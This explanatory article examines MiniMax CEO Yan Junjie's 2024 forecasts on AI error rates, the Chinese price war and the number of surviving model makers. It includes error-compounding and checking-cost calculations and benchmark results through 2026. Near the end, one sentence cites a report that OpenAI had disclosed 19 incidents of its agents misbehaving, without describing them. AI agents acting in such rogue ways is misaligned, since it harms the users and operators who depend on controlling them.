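# Yan Junjie at the 2024 World AI Conference: error rates, cost and the pace of progress

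## What Yan Junjie said in Shanghai in July 2024

Yan Junjie (born 1989) is a Chinese computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence company MiniMax and is its chief executive. In July 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he argued that the most important task in his field was to reduce the error rates of AI models. He also welcomed the steep price cuts then under way in the Chinese market. He predicted how fast the technology would improve and how few of the companies building it would survive, and gave dates for some of these predictions.

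Yan came from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. He received his doctorate from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015 and went to SenseTime, a Chinese company known for image recognition, where he rose from intern to vice president. In December 2021 he left to start MiniMax. By the summer of 2024 it was selling other businesses access to its models and running consumer apps, including Xingye, in which users chat with invented characters. *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax* (Sun, 2024), an article on the technology news site TMTPost, put MiniMax's valuation above $2.5 billion and listed the internet giants Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. Both also competed with MiniMax. The company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and began preparing for a second listing, on the Chinese mainland, a few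 months later, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

The conference ran from 4 to 6 July 2024. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Guide to WAIC 2024* (2024) announced 52,000 square metres of exhibits, with large models, computing power, robotics and autonomous driving as the main fields. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission later counted more than 300,000 visitors, 107 forums and nearly a hundred large models on show.

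A large model is a neural network that can do many tasks, such as answering questions, translating or writing code, after training on very large amounts of text or other data. Training means adjusting the network's internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions, until its output fits the data better. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. MiniMax, in the glossary of its Hong Kong listing document, gives the example of a user who types a message into the company's app and receives generated text. A provider pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it, so the inference bill grows with the number of users. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about a word or part of a word, and providers commonly charge by the token. For ChatGPT, 1,000 tokens come to about 750 English words, according to *The race to lead China's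 AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024).

### The market in the summer of 2024

Chinese developers compared their models with GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released in March 2023. In May 2024 the investor and researcher Kai-Fu Lee announced that the newest model from his company, 01.AI, had beaten GPT-4 on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models (Cheng 2024, *AI expert's large model beats OpenAI's GPT-4*). The Shanghai government's *Chinese developers vaunt their intelligence at technology exhibition* (2024) reports that SenseTime presented a model at the conference that it rated level with GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer version. But after touring the halls, Shao (2024), in *A trip to Shanghai's AI mega-conference*, agreed with Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who had said earlier that year that China was at least two years behind the United States.

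In May, Lim put the number of these models in China at more than 200, and by July China Daily reported an official count of more than 330. At the conference, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, criticized this "war of a hundred models" as a waste of society's resources and of computing power (Chen, *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*). Li wanted to see applications instead.

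With so many similar products on offer, providers had begun to compete on price. The Chinese developer DeepSeek started the price war in early May 2024 with the release of DeepSeek-V2, a very cheap model. About a week later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set the price of its best Doubao model at 0.0008 yuan (about a hundredth of a US cent) per 1,000 tokens, which it said was 99% below the industry average for business customers. The following week Alibaba cut the prices of some of its Qwen models by up to 97%, and within hours Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses, Lim reported. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who covered the opening of the conference for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, reported that Alibaba had cut the price of text input to Qwen-Long from 0.02 yuan per 1,000 tokens to 0.0005, so one yuan bought two million tokens instead of 50,000.

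Some price cuts were less deep than the headlines suggested. Wang and Wang (2024), in *人工智能大模型"价格战"的原因及影响分析* (an analysis of the price war's causes and effects), pointed out that the free models were mainly lightweight ones. They attributed the cuts to falling costs, the wish to collect data and competition for users, and expected them to leave start-ups less room to survive. As the founder of one such start-up, MiniMax, Yan had more reason than most people at the conference to complain about the price war. A Baidu manager there expected it to last at least another year.

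### The remarks

On 4 July Yan joined a panel on "Constructing a New Value Chain Driven by Large Models". Wallstreetcn's *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu AI* (2024) lists the other speakers as Zhang Peng, who ran the rival model developer Zhipu AI and thought the price war would not last long; Xu Bin, the general manager of a state-supported centre for humanoid robots; and Xie Ling, the founder of a company it names as Yufeng Future. Yan also talked with reporters at the conference. His remarks survive in press summaries, with only a few direct quotations. His keynote at the following year's conference is much better documented, because MiniMax (2025) published a full transcript.

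Most of the claims come from Sun, whose article appeared on 5 July and draws on both the panel and a conversation with Yan after it. On the panel, Yan called reducing the overall error rate the most critical issue for large models. The error rate is the share of tasks or questions that a model gets wrong, and it has a definite value only for a stated set of tasks. He named three ways to reduce it: more efficient training, new network structures (ways of arranging the calculations inside the model), and better alignment, which means training a model to do what its users and makers intend. In Sun's paraphrase, this work aimed to bring the error rate down to single digits "within six months to a year", or between January and July 2025, at which point models could truly assist people with their tasks. Because Sun does not quote Yan directly here, it is hard to tell how far Yan was predicting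 this result and how far he was setting a target. It is also unclear whether he meant MiniMax's models or everybody's.

Two later reports support part of this. In September 2024, Wenhui Daily (2024) reported Yan as saying at another Shanghai conference that a single-digit error rate could turn AI from an assistant into a productive force and bring products for a truly mass public. A few days earlier, *MiniMax Unveils Its First AI HD Video Generation Model* (Sun, 2024) listed lower error rates among three challenges that MiniMax had set itself, along with unlimited input and output length and handling several media. More than one report therefore supports the importance he gave to errors and the 10% threshold. The deadline of six months to a year still rests on a single report, since neither September article repeats it.

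Yan told the panel that the general fall in prices was good, because lower costs would bring AI companies more users who stayed longer, and the added traffic would help them find better business models. Talking to Sun about the domestic market, he conceded that companies were competing on price because most Chinese models and products were alike, but he thought the competition pushed the technology forward. He also told Sun that reducing errors was a short-term priority for MiniMax, because users engage less with a model that is often wrong, and that the main goal was to improve the company's text models.

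He was more patient about products. Sun asked about a "killer app", an application on the scale of WeChat or TikTok, and Yan answered that AI had great potential for one but that no existing app was there yet. The article's headline describes such apps as "expected in three years". In the quotation, Yan first says that it may take "around three years" to make something for the masses, then that he expects a killer app "at least three years from now". The second wording makes July 2027 the earliest date and sets no latest date.

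Yan made the forecast about survivors in a separate conversation with Sina Technology, a Chinese news service. Its reporter, Wen, quotes him as saying that only five large model companies would be left in the world and that he did not know how many would be Chinese. He gave no date. He was responding in part to the venture capitalist Zhu Xiaohu, who had predicted that no independent large model company would exist in five years. Yan granted that this was "indeed a big challenge". He reasoned from the arrival of the mobile internet, when, by his estimate, older companies such as Tencent and Alibaba kept about 60% of the market and newcomers such as ByteDance took about 40%. He expected newcomers to get a smaller share in AI, with a split of 7 to 3, 8 to 2 or even 9 to 1.

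The Shanghai government page has a more hopeful version of this forecast. According to the page, Yan expects five *models* to dominate the global market, and Chinese developers have room to reach the top because only two or perhaps three American firms are there. This goes further than the answer Wen recorded, and it is unclear whether the conclusion about Chinese developers was Yan's or the writer's.

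Finally, Yan told Sun that the best American models were stronger than the best Chinese ones, but that China had more engineers, which could give it three to five times the workforce of Silicon Valley.

### The conflicting error figures

Two reports give numbers for Yan's remarks on errors, and they do not agree. Sun reports that Yan gave error rates of around 60–70% for the models of Chinese companies trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and 30–40% for GPT-4. The Shanghai government's page, a general article on the exhibition from 16 July, gives accuracy, the share of answers a model gets right. It attributes to the company MiniMax figures of about 60–70% for GPT-4 and close to 60% for "domestic models like MiniMax". Accuracy and error rate add up to 100%, so the two sets of figures are easy to compare.

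| Report | Figures given as | Error rate of GPT-4 | Error rate of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Error | 30–40% | 60–70% |
| Shanghai government | Accuracy | 30–40% | A little over 40% |

The reports match exactly on GPT-4, which suggests that both draw on the same assessment, but they differ by some 20 to 30 percentage points on Chinese models. A typical Chinese model fails about twice as often as GPT-4 in Sun's version, while its error rate is nearly as low as GPT-4's in the Shanghai version.

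The speakers may have meant different models. Sun's figure is for the many domestic companies pursuing ChatGPT, most of them presumably weaker than the leaders, while the Shanghai figure is for MiniMax and similar models, so both could be right. But somebody may also have confused accuracy with error. If Yan said that Chinese models were right close to 60% of the time, a listener who took this for an error rate would have written down a number at the bottom of Sun's range. The opposite mistake would turn a true error rate of about 60% into the accuracy on the Shanghai page. Such mistakes are plausible. When MiniMax announced in August 2024 that it handled three billion interactions a day, Sun reported the accompanying token count as more than 3 trillion, while MiniMax's own English account gives 300 trillion.

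Outside evidence helps only a little. Liu (2024) reported in *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* that models from Zhipu AI, Alibaba and Baidu scored just below GPT-4 Turbo, an improved GPT-4, in a January 2024 comparison by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This fits the narrow gap better than the wide one. But the laboratory also found that the Chinese models lagged in complex reasoning, so tasks heavy in reasoning could have produced a wider gap.

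The larger difficulty is that neither report names a test, and error rates vary widely with the test. In June 2024 the same laboratory also gave China's college entrance examination to six openly available models and GPT-4o. Asia News Network's *AI scores high in China's 'gaokao' language tests, low in math* (2024) reports average scores of 81% in English, 67% in Chinese and 36% in mathematics. Read as error rates, these are 19%, 33% and 64%. The rate for the Chinese paper is in the range Sun gives for GPT-4, while the rate for mathematics is in the range she gives for Chinese models.

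Yan's timetable was bolder in the version that gives a starting error rate of 60–70%. To get from there to below 10%, developers would have had to remove about six of every seven errors in at most a year, compared with about three of every four if the rate started at a little over 40%.

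## Why fewer errors and lower prices would spread AI

Yan argued that AI would be used more widely if models made fewer errors, which would make them truly helpful, and if lower prices brought in more users. At its partner event in August 2024, MiniMax linked the two by crediting its users' participation and feedback with "better intelligence". If that is right, a cheaper model attracts more use, which improves the model and attracts still more use.

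The press reports do not explain why Yan set the threshold at 10%, or why a model that is right two times out of three would help so little. Two simple calculations, neither of them Yan's, suggest possible reasons, one based on tasks with many steps and the other on the cost of checking answers.

### Errors over many steps

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. With an error rate of 35%, the middle of the range reported for GPT-4, a ten-step task succeeds about 1.3% of the time. With an error rate of 5%, the success rate is about 60%, and with 2% it is about 82%.

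Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that a task can have ln(s)/ln(p) steps before the chance of success falls to s. For an even chance of success, the limit is fewer than two steps at a 35% error rate, 13 or 14 at 5%, and 34 at 2%. Once errors are rare, halving them roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage, so a gain of two or three points on a test of short questions can matter a lot in longer work.

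This reasoning applies to Yan's figures only if they describe single steps, because figures for whole tasks would already include the compounding.

The formula also leaves out retries. If a model detects each failure and can try a step up to three times, an error rate of 35% per try falls to about 4% per step, and the ten-step task succeeds about 65% of the time. This takes roughly 50% more tries, so lower token prices can help reduce errors by making retries more affordable. Retrying works only if something detects the failure and the next try has a fresh chance of success. A model that has misunderstood the request may keep repeating the same mistake.

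Errors are also unevenly distributed. In an extreme case, a model might get every step right on 65% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest. Its average error rate per step would still be 35%, but it would complete 65% of ten-step tasks instead of 1.3%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related objection about text, arguing that a small share of key tokens carries most of the risk of error and that models routinely correct themselves partway through an answer.

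Errors can also cause further errors, which makes the formula too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this experiment, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the models became at turn 100. This did not happen to Qwen3 models that worked through a problem before answering. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise found that the failure rate of agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own, rises during long runs. It advises companies to plan for worse performance than the formula predicts.

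Other evidence points the opposite way. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure per unit of task length, as the formula assumes. Its author, Toby Ord, has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant. The formula therefore explains why small error rates matter, but it does not reliably predict success rates for real work.

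Careful engineering can also avoid this problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. The method mainly requires that the model often gives the right answer to each step and gives no single wrong answer more often. A long task then does not need a nearly perfect model, though it does need many more tokens.

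### The cost of checking

Compounding makes every reduction in errors valuable, but it doesn't make 10% a threshold. A threshold appears when a user has to decide whether to check the model's work. Suppose one attempt costs c, checking it costs v, an uncaught error costs L, and the error rate is e. A user who checks every answer and retries after each failure pays c + v per attempt and needs 1/(1−e) attempts on average, so a correct answer costs (c+v)/(1−e). A user who checks nothing pays c + eL per answer, including the expected damage from errors.

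As an illustration, let a try cost one cent, a check $1 and an undetected error $20:

| Error rate | Check every answer | Check nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.55 | $7.01 |
| 5% | $1.06 | $1.01 |
| 2% | $1.03 | $0.41 |

The user has to check every answer at an error rate of 35%, but checking wastes money at 2%. Checking and not checking cost the same at about 5.3%, which is close to v/L, the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. Above that rate, better models save the user fairly little because each check still costs a dollar. Below it, the user can stop checking, and the cost of an answer falls quickly.

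The threshold is about 11% for tasks where an error costs ten times as much as a check, and about 1% where it costs a hundred times as much. A single-digit target therefore suits a broad middle range of office work, but it is imprecise, because the user in the example should still check everything at a 9% error rate. *MiniMax Talks About the Survival Battle of Large Models* (Huang, 2024) reports a stricter target from Liu Hua, a vice president of MiniMax, in December 2024. Liu said that an error rate of about 30% had made the previous generation of GPT models unsuitable for some serious uses, and that the rate should ideally fall to 2–3%.

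In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) also add running cost to expected damage, and they include a charge for waiting time. They suggest that an error costs about $1 in a shop's search engine, and they estimate from malpractice payouts that an error in a medical diagnosis costs about $333. If checking an answer cost $1, search results would not be worth checking at any error rate, while diagnoses would be worth checking until the error rate fell to about 0.3%.

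Theory also supports the idea of a sudden change in behaviour. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. They find that a very small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can switch the worker from one of these options to another. They also find that a worker who bears only part of the damage from errors will stop checking too early from the employer's point of view. In the example above, a worker who loses $10 from an error that costs the employer $20 would stop checking once the error rate fell to 11%, instead of 5.3%.

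Both calculations consider only the error rate, but a model that indicates which answers are likely to be wrong can save more labour than a slightly more accurate one that doesn't. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on financial documents. Tools that only did the task were wrong on about 4% of items, well within Yan's single digits, but reviewers still had to check every item to keep the remaining errors under 1%, because nothing showed them where the mistakes were. When the tools also had to cite their sources and state their confidence, accuracy dropped slightly, but the share of items to review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed under 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups.

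Cheaper tokens make little difference in the first row of the table. A tenfold price cut, from one cent to a tenth of a cent, lowers the cost of a good answer from $1.55 to $1.54, because nearly all of that cost pays for the person who checks the answer. Even with a 2% error rate and no checks, the price cut saves only about one cent out of 41 cents.

Prices matter much more where answers are easy to check and errors do little harm. A user of MiniMax's app Xingye sees at once whether an invented character's reply is any good, and a bad reply does little harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives this explanation for the early success of chatbots and image generators. Prices also matter more where a computer can do the checking. If v is close to zero, a good answer costs c/(1−e), so a tenfold price cut makes it ten times cheaper. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of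 software with automatic tests, which let an agent find and correct many of its own mistakes. Yan's two claims therefore apply most directly to different uses. Lower prices would spread AI first in entertainment and in work that computers can check, while lower error rates would spread it in work that people now have to check.

### Training, network structure and alignment

The first way Yan named to lower errors was more efficient training, which means a model learns more from the same computing power. A company can then use more data, train a larger model or run more experiments, all of which tend to reduce errors.

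When Yan spoke of new network structures, he probably meant mainly the two that MiniMax presented the following month. A mixture of experts uses only a few of its many parts for each token, so the model can grow without a matching rise in the work per token. Linear attention changes how a model relates each token to the earlier ones, so that the work grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of the length. Both make a model cheaper to run, and Yan thought they would also make it better. He told reporters in August that speed means getting a better model from the same computing power, according to Pandaily's *MiniMax Releases Its First Text-to-Video Model*. MiniMax later used the saved computation in another way. *MiniMax-M1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of attention that needs less computation as a way to let a model compute for longer before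 it answers.

Yan used "alignment" in a narrower sense than much of the writing on AI safety, where it often means keeping very capable systems from pursuing goals that people do not want. He listed it among the ways to make models useful. After its first training on raw text, a model can continue a text plausibly, but the result may not be what the user asked for. Further training on examples and on people's judgments of its answers teaches it to follow instructions, which removes errors that come from misreading a request. Wei Weiye, who ran MiniMax's platform for business customers, said in August that poor compliance with instructions was one reason models disappoint, Pandaily reported. In the reports of his July remarks, Yan does not mention the loss of human control over AI.

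### Errors and cost against scale

Building larger models with more data and computing power is one of the main ways of lowering errors. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models carried out many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first step. The reports do not support the reading that Yan treated lower errors and cost as alternatives to scale.

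MiniMax was also building very large models. Its April announcement, *The General Large Language Model abab6.5 Series* (2024), described a model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. According to Sun, Yan said in August that the faster of two models with similar algorithms always gains more from additional data. On this view, efficiency is a way to get more out of scale. In December Liu Hua denied that the gains from scale were slowing. In 2026 MiniMax was planning a 2.7-trillion-parameter model, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax plans to open-source a 2.7 trillion parameter model*.

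A larger model usually costs more to run, and whether it is worth the extra money depends again on the cost of an error. Suppose that a larger model costs ten cents a try instead of one and lowers the error rate from 5% to 2%. If an error costs $20, the average cost of an unchecked answer, including errors, falls from $1.01 to $0.50. If an error costs ten cents, as it might in casual chat, the smaller model costs 1.5 cents an answer and the larger one more than ten. Zellinger and Thomson found the same pattern when they compared models that reason at length with cheaper ones on hard mathematics questions. When waiting time did not matter, the more expensive models were worth their price once a mistake cost more than a cent. When waiting time was valued at $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost $10 before they were worth it.

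### Zhang Peng and Robin Li

Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI was more sceptical than Yan about the price war. Wallstreetcn reported that he accepted prices were falling mainly because the technology was improving and costs were coming down. But he thought excessive cuts did no good, did not follow normal business logic and would not last, although users benefited for the moment. He thought a company should instead offer a better service that helps its customers create more value, and earn its return from that value.

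His objection is strongest against prices below the cost of inference. At such prices, every new user adds to the provider's losses, and heavy use does not show that anyone would pay the full cost. A start-up may run out of money for the research that would lower its error rate, while a richer competitor can absorb the losses. According to Xu and colleagues, the Baidu manager who predicted another year of price war also expected companies with weak cloud infrastructure to drop out. That would favour Baidu and Alibaba over firms like MiniMax.

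Yan's argument still holds only if costs fall fast enough to catch up with prices, or if investors cover the gap. It is unclear from Sun's report which he had in mind, because the report treats lower prices and lower costs as the same. A year later, Yan spoke directly about inference costs and forecast another tenfold fall, according to TechNode's *MiniMax CEO predicts another 10x drop in AI inference costs* (2025). He and Zhang agree on price cuts that only follow falling costs. They disagree about deeper cuts, which Yan thought would push the technology forward. They largely agree about errors, since Zhang also said models needed a breakthrough in accuracy, as well as in handling images, sound and other kinds of input.

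Robin Li of Baidu challenged Yan's priorities more directly. He told the conference that a model without applications is worthless. Wenhui Daily reported his example of a courier company whose customers can send a parcel with one picture or one sentence. The average time to place an order had fallen from more than three minutes to 19 seconds, and a model could handle over 90% of after-sales problems. Li also warned against a "super app trap", the belief that only an app with a billion daily users counts as a success. He thought this belief was left over from the mobile internet, and he preferred extremely capable applications to extremely popular ones.

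The courier example is a good argument against waiting for lower error rates. The task is narrow, the customer can see whether the address is right, and a mistake is easy to correct, so a model can be useful well before its general error rate reaches single digits. Application builders can also reduce errors themselves, because the error rate a customer sees depends on the whole product and not only on the model. Jing Xiandong, the chairman of Ant Group, told the same forum that his company made up for the models' weaknesses in specialist knowledge and complex decisions by giving them expert knowledge and reasoning procedures.

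Yan would have agreed that models need applications, since MiniMax sold several. But he thought applications were held back mainly by the quality of the models, while Li blamed the industry's preoccupation with building models. Yan also still looked forward to a killer app, while Li thought it was a mistake to search for one. Yet Li favoured agents, which depend more on a low error rate than most applications do, because they work through many steps with little supervision.

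## Error rates and the pace of progress since 2024

In December 2024, a month before the earliest date in Yan's forecast, MiniMax's vice president Liu Hua gave his stricter target of a 2–3% error rate, down from about 30% for earlier GPT models. Huang reported that Liu meant the target for serious production, scientific research and design. Liu set no date for reaching it. Even if Yan's forecast came true, models might still make too many errors for the uses MiniMax had in mind.

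KrASIA's *Forget the price wars*, from early 2025, reports that some people in the industry thought breakthroughs in the underlying technology had slowed since 2024. Liu disagreed and pointed to a second source of improvement that developers had found that year. Models also do better when they use more computing power during inference, for example by working through a problem at length before they answer.

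### Scores in the first half of 2025

Neither Yan nor Liu named a test, so a fair check of the forecast has to use several. Four well-known benchmarks cover different kinds of work. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, which a model normally has to answer from memory. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software, and a repair counts only if the program then passes its tests. In τ-bench, the model plays a customer service agent for a shop or an airline and has to look up and change records while following the company's rules.

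The table gives error rates from the months in which Yan expected them to be in single digits. The MMLU figure for American models comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a harder test because models had passed 90% on MMLU. The other figures are the developers' own results.

| Benchmark | Leading American models | MiniMax's models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Under 10% (January 2025) | 11.5% (Text-01, January 2025) |
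| SimpleQA | 37.5% (GPT-4.5, February 2025) | 81.5% (M1, June 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.3% (Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025) | 44% (M1, June 2025) |
| τ-bench, shop | 18.6% (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 36.5% (M1, June 2025) |
| τ-bench, airline | 40% (Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025) | 38% (M1, June 2025) |

The forecast came true on MMLU and failed on the other three benchmarks. If Yan was speaking only of MiniMax, it failed on all four, though narrowly on MMLU. The success on MMLU is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o had scored 88.7% in May 2024, two months before Yan spoke, so the best models needed only another point or two.

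The pace of improvement was closer to Yan's forecast than the error rates themselves were. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it reported that GPT-4o solved 33% of the problems. Nine months later Claude Sonnet 4 solved 73%, so the error rate had fallen by about three-fifths. Yan's forecast required the best models' error rate to fall by about three-quarters within a year. Models were improving at software repair almost that fast, but they started from an error rate of 67%, about twice what Yan gave for GPT-4.

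Some failures also depended on how people used the model. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, an error rate of 10%. Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Verified to 80% by having it make several attempts and choosing among them. A company that built a product in 2025 could lower its error rate by using more tokens, though neither method brought the rate below 10% in these tests.

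At the other extreme, any forecast of this kind would have looked badly wrong on Humanity's Last Exam. Its makers asked experts in dozens of subjects for questions at the limits of human knowledge and tried each one on leading models. They rejected any question that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). The best models therefore scored below 10% when the test appeared in January 2025. In July the developer xAI reported 25% for its model Grok 4 without tools, which was among the best results at the time but still meant an error rate of 75%. Such a score mostly reflects how hard the questions are, since people don't face a random sample of them at work.

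### Easier tests run out

By late 2026 a single-digit error rate was no longer unusual on established tests. *FrontierMat* (2026), which presents a benchmark for materials research, mentions that two of Alibaba's Qwen models score about 95% on an older test in the field. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade answers to leading physics benchmarks. They found that some of the evaluations were broken and that the best models scored close to the maximum.

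The physics result matters especially for Liu's target. A few faulty questions or wrong answer keys make little difference to the score when models fail a third of the time, but they can account for most of the measured errors when the rate is 2–3%. Telling a 3% error rate from a 6% one therefore requires checking the test as carefully as the model. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain a mistake, so a model that answered all of them correctly might still appear to miss Liu's target.

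People make mistakes on these tests too. SimpleBench consists of more than 200 everyday reasoning problems and trick questions, written so that people without special knowledge would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, an error rate of about 16%. The benchmark's website gives Claude Fable a slightly lower score, 81.9%, but the benchmark's makers have since struck out the statement that people outperform every model they tested. To meet a demand for a single-digit error rate on such questions, a model would have to do better than most of its users could.

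Researchers have kept writing harder tests. *FrontierMat* contains 129 problems that none of the general-purpose models in its comparison solved. A forecast about error rates can be settled only for a fixed set of questions, because researchers always move on to questions that models still get wrong. On fixed sets, Yan was right about the direction but too early, by a margin that depends on the task.

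### Being right every time

Most of these scores count how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google published in November 2026, also measures how often a model is right on every try. The paper begins by noting that AI has reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, but that leading models can still fail at tasks people find trivial. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

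The benchmark has 544 such questions in 20 categories, including counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions about format. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that they form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question only if it was easy to explain, people could solve it with common sense, and a failure by a leading model would seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

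They then tested 18 models, both leading ones and faster, cheaper ones. The best five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with the highest going to a model Faisal names as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Lack of ability does not explain the drop. When given several chances, the top five models found a right answer in every family, and the weakest of a dozen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still reached 98.5%. Rates of consistent success among the dozen ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6%.

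Consistency is more relevant to Yan's argument, because he wanted models that could truly assist people with their work. Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time. The first always succeeds on 97 of 100 kinds of task and always fails on the other three, so its users can learn which three to avoid and stop checking the rest. The second fails at random on 3% of tries, whatever the task. It will get four tries in a row right 89% of the time, and its users never learn when to check. Both models get the same single-try score, but anyone who wants to hand over a weekly report, or a job with many steps in which errors compound, will soon notice the difference.

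On single tries, the top five had error rates of 2–4% on these questions, about the level Liu asked for. On the stricter measure, their average was 14%, still above Yan's threshold, and only the best, at 7.6%, was clearly below it. These results came 16 months after the last date in his forecast, and the tasks were far simpler than a day's office work.

The selection of questions makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because at least one model had failed each original question in May or June 2026. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less there than it did with text and symbols. Yan told Sun in 2024 that his main goal was to improve MiniMax's text models. Someone who uses a leading model only for text can probably expect fewer errors than the overall figures suggest.

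Even a perfect measure of consistency would leave out how serious the errors are. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and an average error rate would count each of them the same as a minor counting mistake. A few serious errors can outweigh an improvement in the average. Suppose one model errs 5% of the time and every error costs $20, so the expected damage is $1 per task. A second model errs 2% of the time, but one in a hundred of its errors costs $10,000 and the rest cost $20. Its expected damage is about $2.40 per task, although it makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

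### The gap between Chinese and American models

Reports of Yan's July 2024 figures conflict on whether Chinese models were far behind GPT-4 or only slightly behind it. Several later sources put the gap at a few per cent, but their percentages do not all measure the same thing.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model 1,464, according to 汤 (2026), in *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (a report on a rare interview with MiniMax's founder). Stanford puts the gap at 2.7% and says the two countries have swapped the lead several times since early 2025.

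The 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by the Chinese model's score. This percentage depends on where Arena's scale starts, because its scores work like chess ratings, in which only differences have meaning. If the scale had started 1,000 points higher, the same two models would be 1.6% apart. Converting the 39 points into votes is more informative. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which is a small lead. However, this lead reflects the questions that visitors to a website like to ask, and on many of those both models may do well enough that people choose between them on style.

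Yan's own estimate dates from December 2025, when Lawrence Burns, a manager of the British investment trust Scottish Mortgage, visited him in China. Burns came away with the claim that the best Chinese models had about 95% of the performance of the best American ones, at a tenth of the cost. The two men discussed the subject again on the trust's podcast, *Invest in Progress*, in an interview released on 3 November 2026. Burns was an interested party, because his trust had bought MiniMax shares when the company went public and still held about £20 million worth, according to *下跌周期中的MinMax*, an article on the Chinese site of TMTPost (钛媒体).

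When Burns asked how the gap had changed, Yan gave no new percentage. According to 钛媒体's *MiniMax怎样实现AGI？* (How will MiniMax achieve AGI?), he said that Chinese and American models had improved at about the same pace for three years, and that the last 5% might be much harder to close than the first 95%. He also thought both sides were still at an early stage.

The significance of reaching 95% of the performance depends heavily on the test. If the American model gets 95% of the questions right, a Chinese model with 95% of its score gets about 90% right and makes about twice as many errors. If the American model gets only 40% right, the Chinese one gets 38%, and their error rates are almost the same. By the standard Yan himself proposed in 2024, the first gap is large and the second hardly matters.

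The estimate is even compatible with no catching up at all. At the wider gap from July 2024, Chinese models had error rates of about 65% and GPT-4 had 35%, which gave the Chinese models 54% of GPT-4's accuracy. If both sides then improved at the same pace and cut their error rates by a factor of seven, the Chinese models would have an error rate of about 9% and the American ones 5%. The Chinese models would reach 95% of the American accuracy but still make almost twice as many errors. This may be roughly what Yan meant, since it fits both his percentage and his remark about equal pace. It would also explain why the remaining 5% is so hard to close, because Chinese developers would have to remove nearly half of their models' remaining errors while the American models did not improve.

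Two models that differ in ability can also get nearly equal scores on a test that is easy for both. The two Qwen models that score about 95% on the older materials test differ by only a tenth of a point there, but by 18.7 points on *FrontierMat*.

An independent ranking from September 2026 looks less favourable to China than either percentage. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from many benchmarks into one index, and *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (范, 2026) reports that models from outside China took the top six places. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 was seventh, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ninth and one of Alibaba's Qwen models thirteenth. None of the three best Chinese models came from MiniMax, and 范 considers MiniMax's main attraction to be price, not quality.

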